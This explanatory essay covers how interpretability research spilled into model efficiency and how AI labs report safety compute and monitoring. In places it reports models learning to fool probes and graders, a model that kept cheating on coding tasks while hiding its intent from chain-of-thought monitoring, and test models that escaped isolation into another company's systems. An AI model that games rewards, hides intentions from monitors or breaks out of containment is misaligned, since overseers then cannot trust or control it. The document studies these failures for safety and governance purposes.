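In-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt, made GPT-3 so useful, and induction heads may explain much of it. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the transformers they studied, most of it appeared suddenly, early in training, just as induction heads formed. The sudden change interested them partly for safety reasons, because dangerous behaviour might also appear without warning.

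Removing induction heads from small models showed that the heads caused the improvement. The original evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later removal experiment on models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, both models predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

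### From a circuit to a design target

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead updates a fixed-size memory with each token, so its computation grows nearly in proportion to length. In 2022, however, such models were still clearly worse than transformers at language.

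*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to investigate why state space models did worse than attention at language modeling. Olsson and colleagues had connected both tests to in-context learning. In the induction test, a model must recall which token followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both tests, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the induction test.

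Fu and colleagues then designed a layer called H3 to supply the missing skills. One part holds recent tokens, another stores information for longer, and multiplication lets the layer compare the two. H3 scored 100% on the induction test and 99.8% on associative recall.

They also trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A transformer scored 20.6.

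| Type of layer | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier design | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 trailed the transformer by 0.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the earlier design. With two attention layers added, both designs beat the transformer, and H3 was only 0.2 points better than the earlier design, which had almost completely failed the induction test. The attention layers therefore account for most of the H3 hybrid's success. Larger H3 hybrids also generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers, which would save a company money on every answer.

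Hyena, a design from February 2023, removed attention altogether. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) describes its design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". Each test took a few minutes at most, so the researchers could compare many designs before training a language model. In a post about the project, Poli and colleagues listed the induction-head research among the work that had made Hyena possible. With 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity using 20% less training computation. On sequences of 64,000 tokens, its main operation ran 100 times as fast as an optimized version of attention.

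The tests turned out to be too easy. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models for *Zoology* (2023) and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed a well-tuned transformer. About 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model 20 times its size.

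The earlier tests required only one recall per sequence, from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), and found that adding a little selective attention closed up to 97.4% of the gap. They also trace research on associative recall back to 1969 and cite machine-learning work on the task from 2014 and 2016. So the interpretability researchers did not invent the task, but they gave designers a good reason to think it mattered for language models.

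### Recall in the models of 2026

Recall tests became a routine part of designing alternatives to attention. *Mamba* (2023) cites Olsson and colleagues for an induction test, which its state space model solved perfectly. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) proposes using six small tasks to choose between designs, and three of those tasks test kinds of recall. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) calls multi-query associative recall (MQAR) a standard diagnostic.

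Several leading models now use linear attention, which also has a fixed-size memory. The most successful versions update it with the delta rule:

new S = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here S is the memory, k is a key such as "Mira", v is the value to store with it, such as "Voss", and Sk is what the memory currently returns for that key. The rule writes only the correction. Suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length 1 and the new value is 5. With β at 1, the memory will return 5 after the update. Simply adding the new value would make it return 8, mixing the old association with the new one.

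Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are two versions of this rule. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined Kimi Delta Attention with ordinary attention, and *MDN* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as "specifically optimized for associative recall". According to *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the Qwen3.5 models use Gated DeltaNet, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash use Kimi Delta Attention. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers among the 93 in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November 2026.

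Linear layers save a lot of memory. In a small Qwen3.5 model, one full-attention layer needs 8 megabytes to store a history of 4,096 tokens, while a linear layer needs 1 megabyte. At a million tokens, the full-attention layer would need about 2 gigabytes and the linear layer would still need 1 megabyte. The effect on overall capability is harder to isolate. According to Kimi's announcement, K3 turns computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but this figure combines the effects of the new attention and several other changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish enough about their best models to show whether they use similar layers.

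*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) credits the H3 hybrid with showing that a small amount of ordinary attention can make up for the weaknesses of state space models. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) lists H3 and Kimi Linear as examples of the hybrid approach.

Safety research deserves less credit. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber had applied the delta rule to linear attention in early 2021, before Anthropic described induction heads. Companies also had a strong reason to make long texts cheaper to process, and engineers would have noticed that their efficient models forgot names. Interpretability research gave them an explanation and a reason to use a test that needed little compute, which probably led to good hybrids months earlier. This is a realised spillover that reached some of the best open models, but the evidence doesn't support crediting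 induction-head research with most of their efficiency.

### Whether to publish

H3 alarmed some safety researchers, and their reaction helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan, in April 2023, to write about publication. They began with the case for openness. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on one another's results, and newcomers can't read documents that circulate only among friends. Publishing also brings criticism, gives researchers the credentials they need and attracts academics to the field.

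The case for secrecy was that most machine-learning researchers who read a paper will care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take a published idea back. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a long record of harmless papers is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Their example was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They thought a breakthrough in understanding it might make transformers easier to interpret and also cut their computing costs tenfold. Because this spillover is only predicted, it should not be counted with the effects of H3.

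They recommended showing risky work to a small trusted group first and publishing low-risk work widely. They considered basic insights into how networks work riskier than methods for detecting a particular property, and thought finding one more circuit carried very little risk.

Researchers consulted on the question disagreed about how secret interpretability research should be. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results only among its members and promised not to use them for capabilities. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought secrecy would hold back a field whose methods still worked poorly. He cared more about which projects people chose, because he thought research that would be harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. Casper thought RLHF deserved more of the attention, because it was already changing the world.

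A contributor called Lucius made a deeper objection. He thought proper alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand that was about as good as GPT-2. Anyone who understood that much could probably build far better models too. On this view, interpretability had been harmless only because it hadn't worked, and success would advance alignment and capabilities together.

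Commenters disagreed about whether interpretability research was already useful to engineers. One argued that the work of Christopher Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, was so widely taught that it must help them. Another replied that courses used it because it was interesting and well presented, and the two discussed betting on whether good engineers would rank any of it among the ten most useful things to read. Olah has said that Anthropic considers no research area "blanket safe to publish". The company weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

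The debate resumed that September with *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), which treated H3 as proof that the worry was more than theoretical. The post also predicted that such architectures were unlikely to become the state of the art, which now looks right for Hyena but too confident for hybrids. Chan replied that no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew, so H3 should change few minds. He was right about the evidence in 2023, but models with trillions of parameters have since included recall-focused layers.

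Another commenter said that many more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment. He blamed this on broad exploration, which he said turns up whatever is easiest to use, and advised researchers to study models' values instead. Defenders of broad exploration answered that a narrow project can solve only the problems its designers already know about. Both sides relied on a few examples. The commenter's main example of a useful alignment method was activation steering, which he thought also gave better evidence about how models behave.

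### Steering a model from the inside

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. To steer a model towards some trait, researchers collect activations from texts with and without the trait and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference, v, while the model runs:

new h = h + αv

Here h is the layer's original activation and α sets how much of v is added. The model's parameters stay the same. In a hypothetical model with only two numbers per layer, activations might average (3, 1) for truthful answers and (1, 2) for false ones, so v is (2, −1). Adding half of v to (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the average for truthful answers.

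Kenneth Li and colleagues published an early version, inference-time intervention, in 2023. It raised a small chat model's score for truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain came from elicitation, since the method gave the model no new facts. It was also a useful product improvement, because chat companies want truthful answers whether or not they care about catastrophic risk.

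Steering has rarely been the best tool for such improvements. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Stanford researchers, prompting steered models best, fine-tuning came second, and every internal method tested did worse. Strong steering can also damage unrelated behaviour. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly released a public version of Claude with an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified. This showed that the feature affected behaviour, but the model brought up the bridge in conversations on almost any subject, which few customers would want.

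### Internal signals in training

Developers can also use these directions before a model is finished. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described persona vectors, directions associated with traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They fine-tuned two open models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters on various datasets and measured how far each model moved along each vector. The size of the shift correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

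The vectors can therefore help screen training data. A developer compares the activations for each example's response with those for the model's own response to the same prompt. If the example's response lies much further along the flattery vector, training on it will probably make the model flatter users more. The method found problem examples that a language model filter had missed.

The researchers also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait, such as flattery, during training and removing it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the flattery, the model's parameters need to change less to produce it. The method limited the unwanted traits with little loss of general ability. It lets a company use imperfect data more safely, which is a commercial gain as well as a safety one.

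In 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used a model's internal features as a reward. Its researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to spot claims the model had probably made up. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a 12-billion-parameter Google model for correcting or withdrawing such claims. Goodfire reported that the finished system was 58% less likely to make things up and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Like the model graders that many developers use, the probes supplied a training signal for a task with no simple answer key, but they were much cheaper to run.

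The main objection is that training on a detector can make it less reliable. A model can learn to fool a probe, as it can a model grader, by making more of the false claims the probe misses, which makes the problem harder to find. Hobbhahn and Chan had compared this to leaking a test, and recommended holding some safety evaluations in reserve. Nanda thought training with interpretability tools could easily help both capabilities and alignment. He wanted researchers to try it, partly to find out whether it would break the tools and make failures subtler.

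The closest evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalized a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing down its intention. Internal detectors may be harder to fool, particularly if they read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Even then, the model can learn to write text that the detector misclassifies. Using a detector to screen data is less risky than using it to reward the model directly, because the model doesn't get thousands of chances to find the detector's mistakes.

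### Disappointing tools and useful probes

Much of the field's effort in 2023 and 2024 went into sparse autoencoders. These networks translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match an idea people recognize, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from one of these networks. Sparse autoencoders were the leading attempt to deal with superposition, so they were a natural place to look for the large spillovers that Hobbhahn and Chan had predicted.

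Sparse autoencoders have so far done less for either safety or capabilities than many researchers hoped. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that simple probes were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December the team announced a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on specific problems where it could measure progress.

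These results weaken the case for fearing a sudden capability breakthrough from interpretability, at least with current tools. They weaken the safety case for complete reverse engineering just as much. They provide less evidence about simpler methods, since ordinary probes, which are also interpretability tools, did best in many of the comparisons.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, defends the practical value of interpretability by defining the field broadly. It argues that close study of attention, including unusually large values and tokens that attract attention for no obvious reason, has led to many fundamental improvements in models. It concedes that much of this study was informal and guided by intuition. Such work shows that understanding models can help improve them, but engineers did much of the work to make models run better, so it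 isn't evidence of spillover from safety research.

The clearest commercial use of safety-motivated interpretability is in safeguards. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version of the classifiers that block dangerous requests. It uses probes that add almost no computation, because they reuse activations Claude has already produced, and sends suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive check. With other improvements, this cut the computation needed to about a fortieth of what an earlier design used. The probes made it cheaper to sell a capable model with its safeguards on, without making Claude more capable.

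## What laboratories report as safety spending

Safety spending measures what a company puts into safety, and a company that gets better at the work may spend less on it. When Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper to run, for example, it kept the safeguard but had less safety spending to report. Outsiders still want the figures because a budget is harder to fake than a mission statement. The main figures so far are three percentages of computing power: a pledge OpenAI made in 2023, an estimate Anthropic published for one week of July 2026, and a figure OpenAI gave in August 2026 for the computing power used for monitoring.

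### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to reach its goal. The company's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period. The pledge covered this one research programme, and work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT was additional.

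OpenAI's promise could mean two things. If the company had secured 10,000 chips, the team might have been due 2,000 of them for all four years, or it might have been due the equivalent of 2,000 chips for one year, which is 500 chips at a time when spread over the four years.

On either reading, the amount was fixed in 2023 while the company kept growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If the number of chips had grown that fast, the 10,000 would have become 270,000 three years later, in mid-2026, and OpenAI could have kept its promise in full by giving the team 2,000 of them, or 0.7%.

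By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep its promise. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that its allotment never came near 20%. Leike, who had resigned a few days earlier, wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and spread its work among other groups. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike's statement supports their account of a shortage, without giving a percentage.

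### Anthropic's estimate for one week in July

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate was part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covered how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents. The 6% is a share of research compute only, which excludes the compute used to answer customers' requests.

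Anthropic itself cautioned that the share doesn't measure its whole effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception uses very little computing, while a colleague's training run may tie up thousands of chips for that month. A company could therefore have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report a share of 6%.

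A single week is also a short sample, because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 6 units of computing on safety research and 94 on other research. If it halts half of the other research for a week, its safety share rises from 6% to 11% without anyone doing more safety research. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated a slowdown.

The figure depends even more on how the company classifies work that serves both aims. Much of what safety teams have produced since 2017 is work of this kind. Suppose 4 of the 94 units went to training model graders that improve the product and also make deception easier to catch. If the company counts them as safety work, its reported safety share is 10%. Now suppose 3 of the original 6 units also improved the product. If the company counts only work with no commercial use, the share is 3%. The highest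 figure is more than three times the lowest, although the week's work is the same.

The 6% is the company's own estimate. Anthropic said in September that it planned to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor measures like this one. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with such evaluators. Their work may make later figures more trustworthy, but the July figure predates it.

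### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of whatever it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's earlier 20% figure.

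Two events led OpenAI to stop reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then, on August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy.

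The overhead is a large alignment tax in the financial sense. However, it is a running cost, like paying guards, and a company could pay it for years without learning how to make models safer. Some of it is also ordinary security, since no company wants its own agents breaking into other firms, whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers of AI.

Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of the work the monitor covers. If a company's work uses 100 units of computing and the monitor covers all of it, monitoring adds 20 units, or 17% of the new total of 120. If the monitor covers only the riskiest tenth of the work, it adds 2 units, or about 2% of the total.

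Anthropic also monitors its agents, but it has mostly published figures on activity, not cost. IT之家 reports that one system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it handled more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to people. These figures don't show whether Anthropic monitors its agents more thoroughly than OpenAI does, or how much it spends on monitoring.

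### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Figure | What it counts | Share of what | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% | Compute promised to the superalignment effort | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | A promise, which former staff and press reports say OpenAI didn't keep |
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work | AI research and development compute | July 13–20, 2026 | The company's estimate |
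| OpenAI, about 20% | Added cost of monitoring | Compute cost of the work it covers | From August 2026 | The company's figure |

It would be easy to read this table as showing that OpenAI is about three times as committed to safety as Anthropic. An example from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, makes the mistake easier to see. They propose that companies regularly publish how they use their computing, and they illustrate the idea with a made-up company:

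| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the research with little effect on capabilities is safety research, this company could say that safety research takes 4% of its computing, or 6% if it counts only the computing used for research (4 out of 68). If it adds the classifiers, safety takes 8% of all computing. It could also say that its safeguards add 19% to the computing used to serve customers (4 on top of 21). All four statements are true of the same company in the same week. The last two percentages in the first table, 6% and about 20%, could in principle come from companies that spend the same.

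### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose its finances and faces legal penalties for misleading people. Anthropic filed its registration statement, called an S-1, on October 26, 2026. It reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that expense paid for research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving Claude's customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

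The split helps an investor judge whether Claude earns more than it costs to run. To work out a safety budget, the investor would also need the research portion broken down by purpose. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development expense, but not that breakdown.

The filing allows a rough guess at the money behind the 6%. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which includes the July week. If research took a little over half of that, and if the week was typical, safety work used roughly $300 million of computing in three months. Anthropic spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023, so it may now spend more than that on safety computing in half a year, even though safety gets only about one-sixteenth of its research capacity. The dollar figure is a better guide to how many experiments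 safety researchers can run, and the percentage is a better guide to whether they are keeping up with the models they study.

The opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe safety mainly as a matter of purpose and governance. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. That purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. These arrangements legally allow directors to spend money on safety that a profit-maximizing company would keep, but they don't set an amount.

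Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, criticizes the company's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, and says Anthropic tells investors that without this, the company will lose to its rivals.

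His reading is a critic's, and part of what he noticed has an innocent explanation. Lawyers write these documents to protect a company from lawsuits, and it is awkward to tell potential investors that the company may spend a great deal on things that don't make money. But this is a reason to be careful with safety figures in general, because the same company has a motive to make its safety spending look large to the public and modest to investors. It can do either honestly when the work serves both safety and capabilities.

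### Counting people and papers

The three percentages come from two companies. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to much larger businesses, and the research totals that Alphabet and Meta publish don't show safety spending because they include work on things like search, phones and headsets. Researchers comparing companies have therefore tended to count people or papers.

Staff counts reflect safety work that depends more on researchers than on computing power. In the best-known count, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the company had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of very capable AI and that about 16 remained. A drop of nearly half is alarming, but the count rests on one former employee's judgement of who belonged in the group. People could disagree, for example, about whether to include someone who trains models to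 refuse dangerous requests. When a company breaks up a safety team and reassigns its members, as OpenAI did, a headcount also doesn't show whether they carry on with the same work or are absorbed into product development.

Headcounts are also becoming less informative because people no longer do all the research. According to IT之家, Anthropic judged that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To produce the figure, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude investigate AI's share of the work in each. At that level of automation, ten safety researchers with a generous computing budget may get more done than thirty without one.

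Outsiders can count safety papers more easily than they can measure spending. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers relevant to safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Their count was meant to show which problems companies neglect, and it is a good way to do that. It is a poor measure of spending because a short paper by two people counts the same as a year's work by a large team. Delaney and his colleagues also warned that companies may have good reasons to keep some safety work private, such as to avoid helping attackers.

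The share of a company's papers that are about safety is an even worse measure of its safety spending than the number of safety papers. A company that keeps most of its capability research private, as Anthropic does, might publish 30 safety papers and 10 capability papers in a year, a safety share of 75%, while most of its researchers and nearly all of its chips were devoted to the next model. The share would rise further if the company published less of its capability research.

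### Calls for a minimum share

Some researchers want companies to commit a share of their research budgets to safety in advance. In the most prominent call for this, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that problems such as overseeing systems more capable than people need research breakthroughs, and that the field was hardly trying to make them. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. This is a strong case for spending much more, but it doesn't establish one third as the right share, which is a judgement about priorities.

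ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on LessWrong, at least tries to derive its numbers. ECI stands for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's sources safety takes about 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost at the low end.

The threshold of 205 points comes from comparing the damage from two disasters. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. At the time of that attack, the strongest public model scored 169. The post assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. Going from $6 billion to $700 billion takes 6.9 doublings, or 34 points, and starting from $3 billion takes 7.9, or 39 points. Adding these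 to 169 gives a range of 203 to 208.

The weakest step is the doubling, which ptd took from an old relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. There's no particular reason a model that can work for twice as long should do twice as much damage. The nuclear comparison also has a problem, because power companies' safety spending goes mostly to containment buildings and backup cooling of known design, while AI safety researchers are still looking for designs that work. If anything, that suggests the share should be larger. ptd calls 25% obviously not enough, but defends it as a demand that companies might accept and that would set a precedent.

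Neither proposal settles where the extra computing should come from. If a company has 100 units of research computing and Anthropic's reported 6% share for safety, raising that share to a third within the same total would cut capability research from 94 units to 67, or by 29%. To keep capability research at 94 units, the company would need another 41 units for safety, which it would have to get by buying chips or serving customers less.

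*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models how a company divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the total chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how long any advance can be delayed. Moving computing from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for the better models that come at the end. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that it is better to take computing from customers when those final models would improve their services a great deal. When the improvement would be smaller, it also makes sense to take computing from capability research.

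In Gan's baseline, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These numbers depend on an assumed rate at which computing turns into safety, which nobody has measured. Committing to a constant share early, before anyone knows how well safety research will work, has little downside in the model, and this result is more useful for the debate over fixed shares.

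That result does not hold when safety work also advances capability. Under a fixed-share rule, a company would have a strong incentive to fill its quota with such work, because it could use the same chips to meet the requirement and improve its products. RLHF, rubric graders and process supervision would all have been attractive candidates. A strict definition of safety work is therefore far more important for a required minimum share than for a voluntary estimate.

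### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is the main American law on the subject so far. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The California law, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and tell the state about serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to disclose what they spend on any of this.

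On September 24, 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a bipartisan AI transparency bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission already pursues companies that deceive consumers, so it would be a plausible enforcer if Congress ever required companies to report the share of their spending that goes to safety. Amodei has outlined a federal law with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. His five principles don't include a minimum safety budget, although evaluators with the access he describes could check whether a company met one.

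As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also tell its shareholders, at least every two years, how well it has served its stated purpose. It can choose its own standards and doesn't have to include spending. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in what the company says will be an annual series, organizes its assessment around five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety. Whether a company has solved those problems is in principle a better measure than how much it spent, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

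Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they use their computing and have third parties audit the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including these breakdowns in the safety frameworks they already publish under California's SB 53. The choice of document matters because the law prohibits materially misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic earned every 20 minutes in the first half of 2026.

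They therefore want companies to start reporting the figures in financial filings, or under a regulation with heavier penalties, as soon as possible. They don't expect this to stop every deception, but they think a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false figure would want their staff to check it first.

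## Rules for separating safety compute from capability compute

The proposals for audited compute figures come from people who want to slow AI development. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, calls this "pacing", meaning delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. A company that promises to slow down has to prove it, and an auditor could check how much of its compute goes into building better models. The rules are therefore meant to cover all of a company's capability research. Safety research is part of what is left over, so these disclosures provide a safety share only as a by-product.

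Dean and Larsen would follow the disclosures with a cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail.

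### From chip logs to a published figure

Under the proposal, the company logs every job in GPU-hours (one processor running for an hour). The entry for a research job lists its owner, code, datasets and chip type. It also links to any AI agent that started the job and any agents that the job started, so an auditor can trace work that no person launched directly. For customers' requests, the log records the model, the amount of text and whether the conversation later feeds into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

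Companies use several kinds of chip, so they have to convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. Suppose safety researchers use 1,000 hours on H100s and capability researchers use 1,000 on a newer chip that does 2.5 times as much work per hour. Safety gets half of the raw hours but only 29% of the H100-equivalent hours (1,000 out of 3,500). Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would show if a company had given its safety team the older chips.

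AI classifiers and people then label each job as capability work or not. The company also estimates how much hardware sat idle as spares, during breakdowns or in newly installed racks.

The report, published perhaps every two weeks, would give the breakdown, the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had labelled as non-capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were going to capability work, the sample would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing all of it. Splitting the work into many small projects wouldn't help the company hide it, because the chance depends on their combined size. Readers would still have to recognize capability work from the company's own description.

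Lifland says the auditors must check that the compute they can see follows the claimed breakdown, and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. The second check is difficult because research can happen outside the company's own research jobs. For example, staff could run it through the model the company sells to customers, or pay for another company's model to do it.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their method could verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think extra measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% despite that motive.

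An error of that size matters much more for a safety budget than for a cap. The sample company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% each on other research and safeguards. A 6% error could mean six points of total compute or 6% of the capability figure, which is 3.8 points. Neither would hide a fall in capability research from 64% to 15%. But 3.8 points is nearly as much as the company spends on other research, and six points is more.

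### Any positive effect counts as capability

The central rule is that compute counts as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Dean and Larsen mainly have in mind experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these.

The rule also covers customers' conversations. In the sample disclosure, 2% of compute serves customers whose conversations the company later uses in training. Adding this to the 64% gives a total capability allocation of 66%.

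The rule is less strict than its wording suggests. Dean and Larsen also define non-capability research as work with "minimal" effects on capabilities, which allows some. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They don't think the exact wording matters much, as long as a company can't get large capability gains out of compute labelled as something else. That is reasonable for a cap, since a few small gains outside it won't defeat its purpose. For a safety budget, the difference between "any" and "minimal" could determine how most of a safety team's work is classified.

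### A definition with exemptions

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a more detailed definition, which has to meet three requirements:

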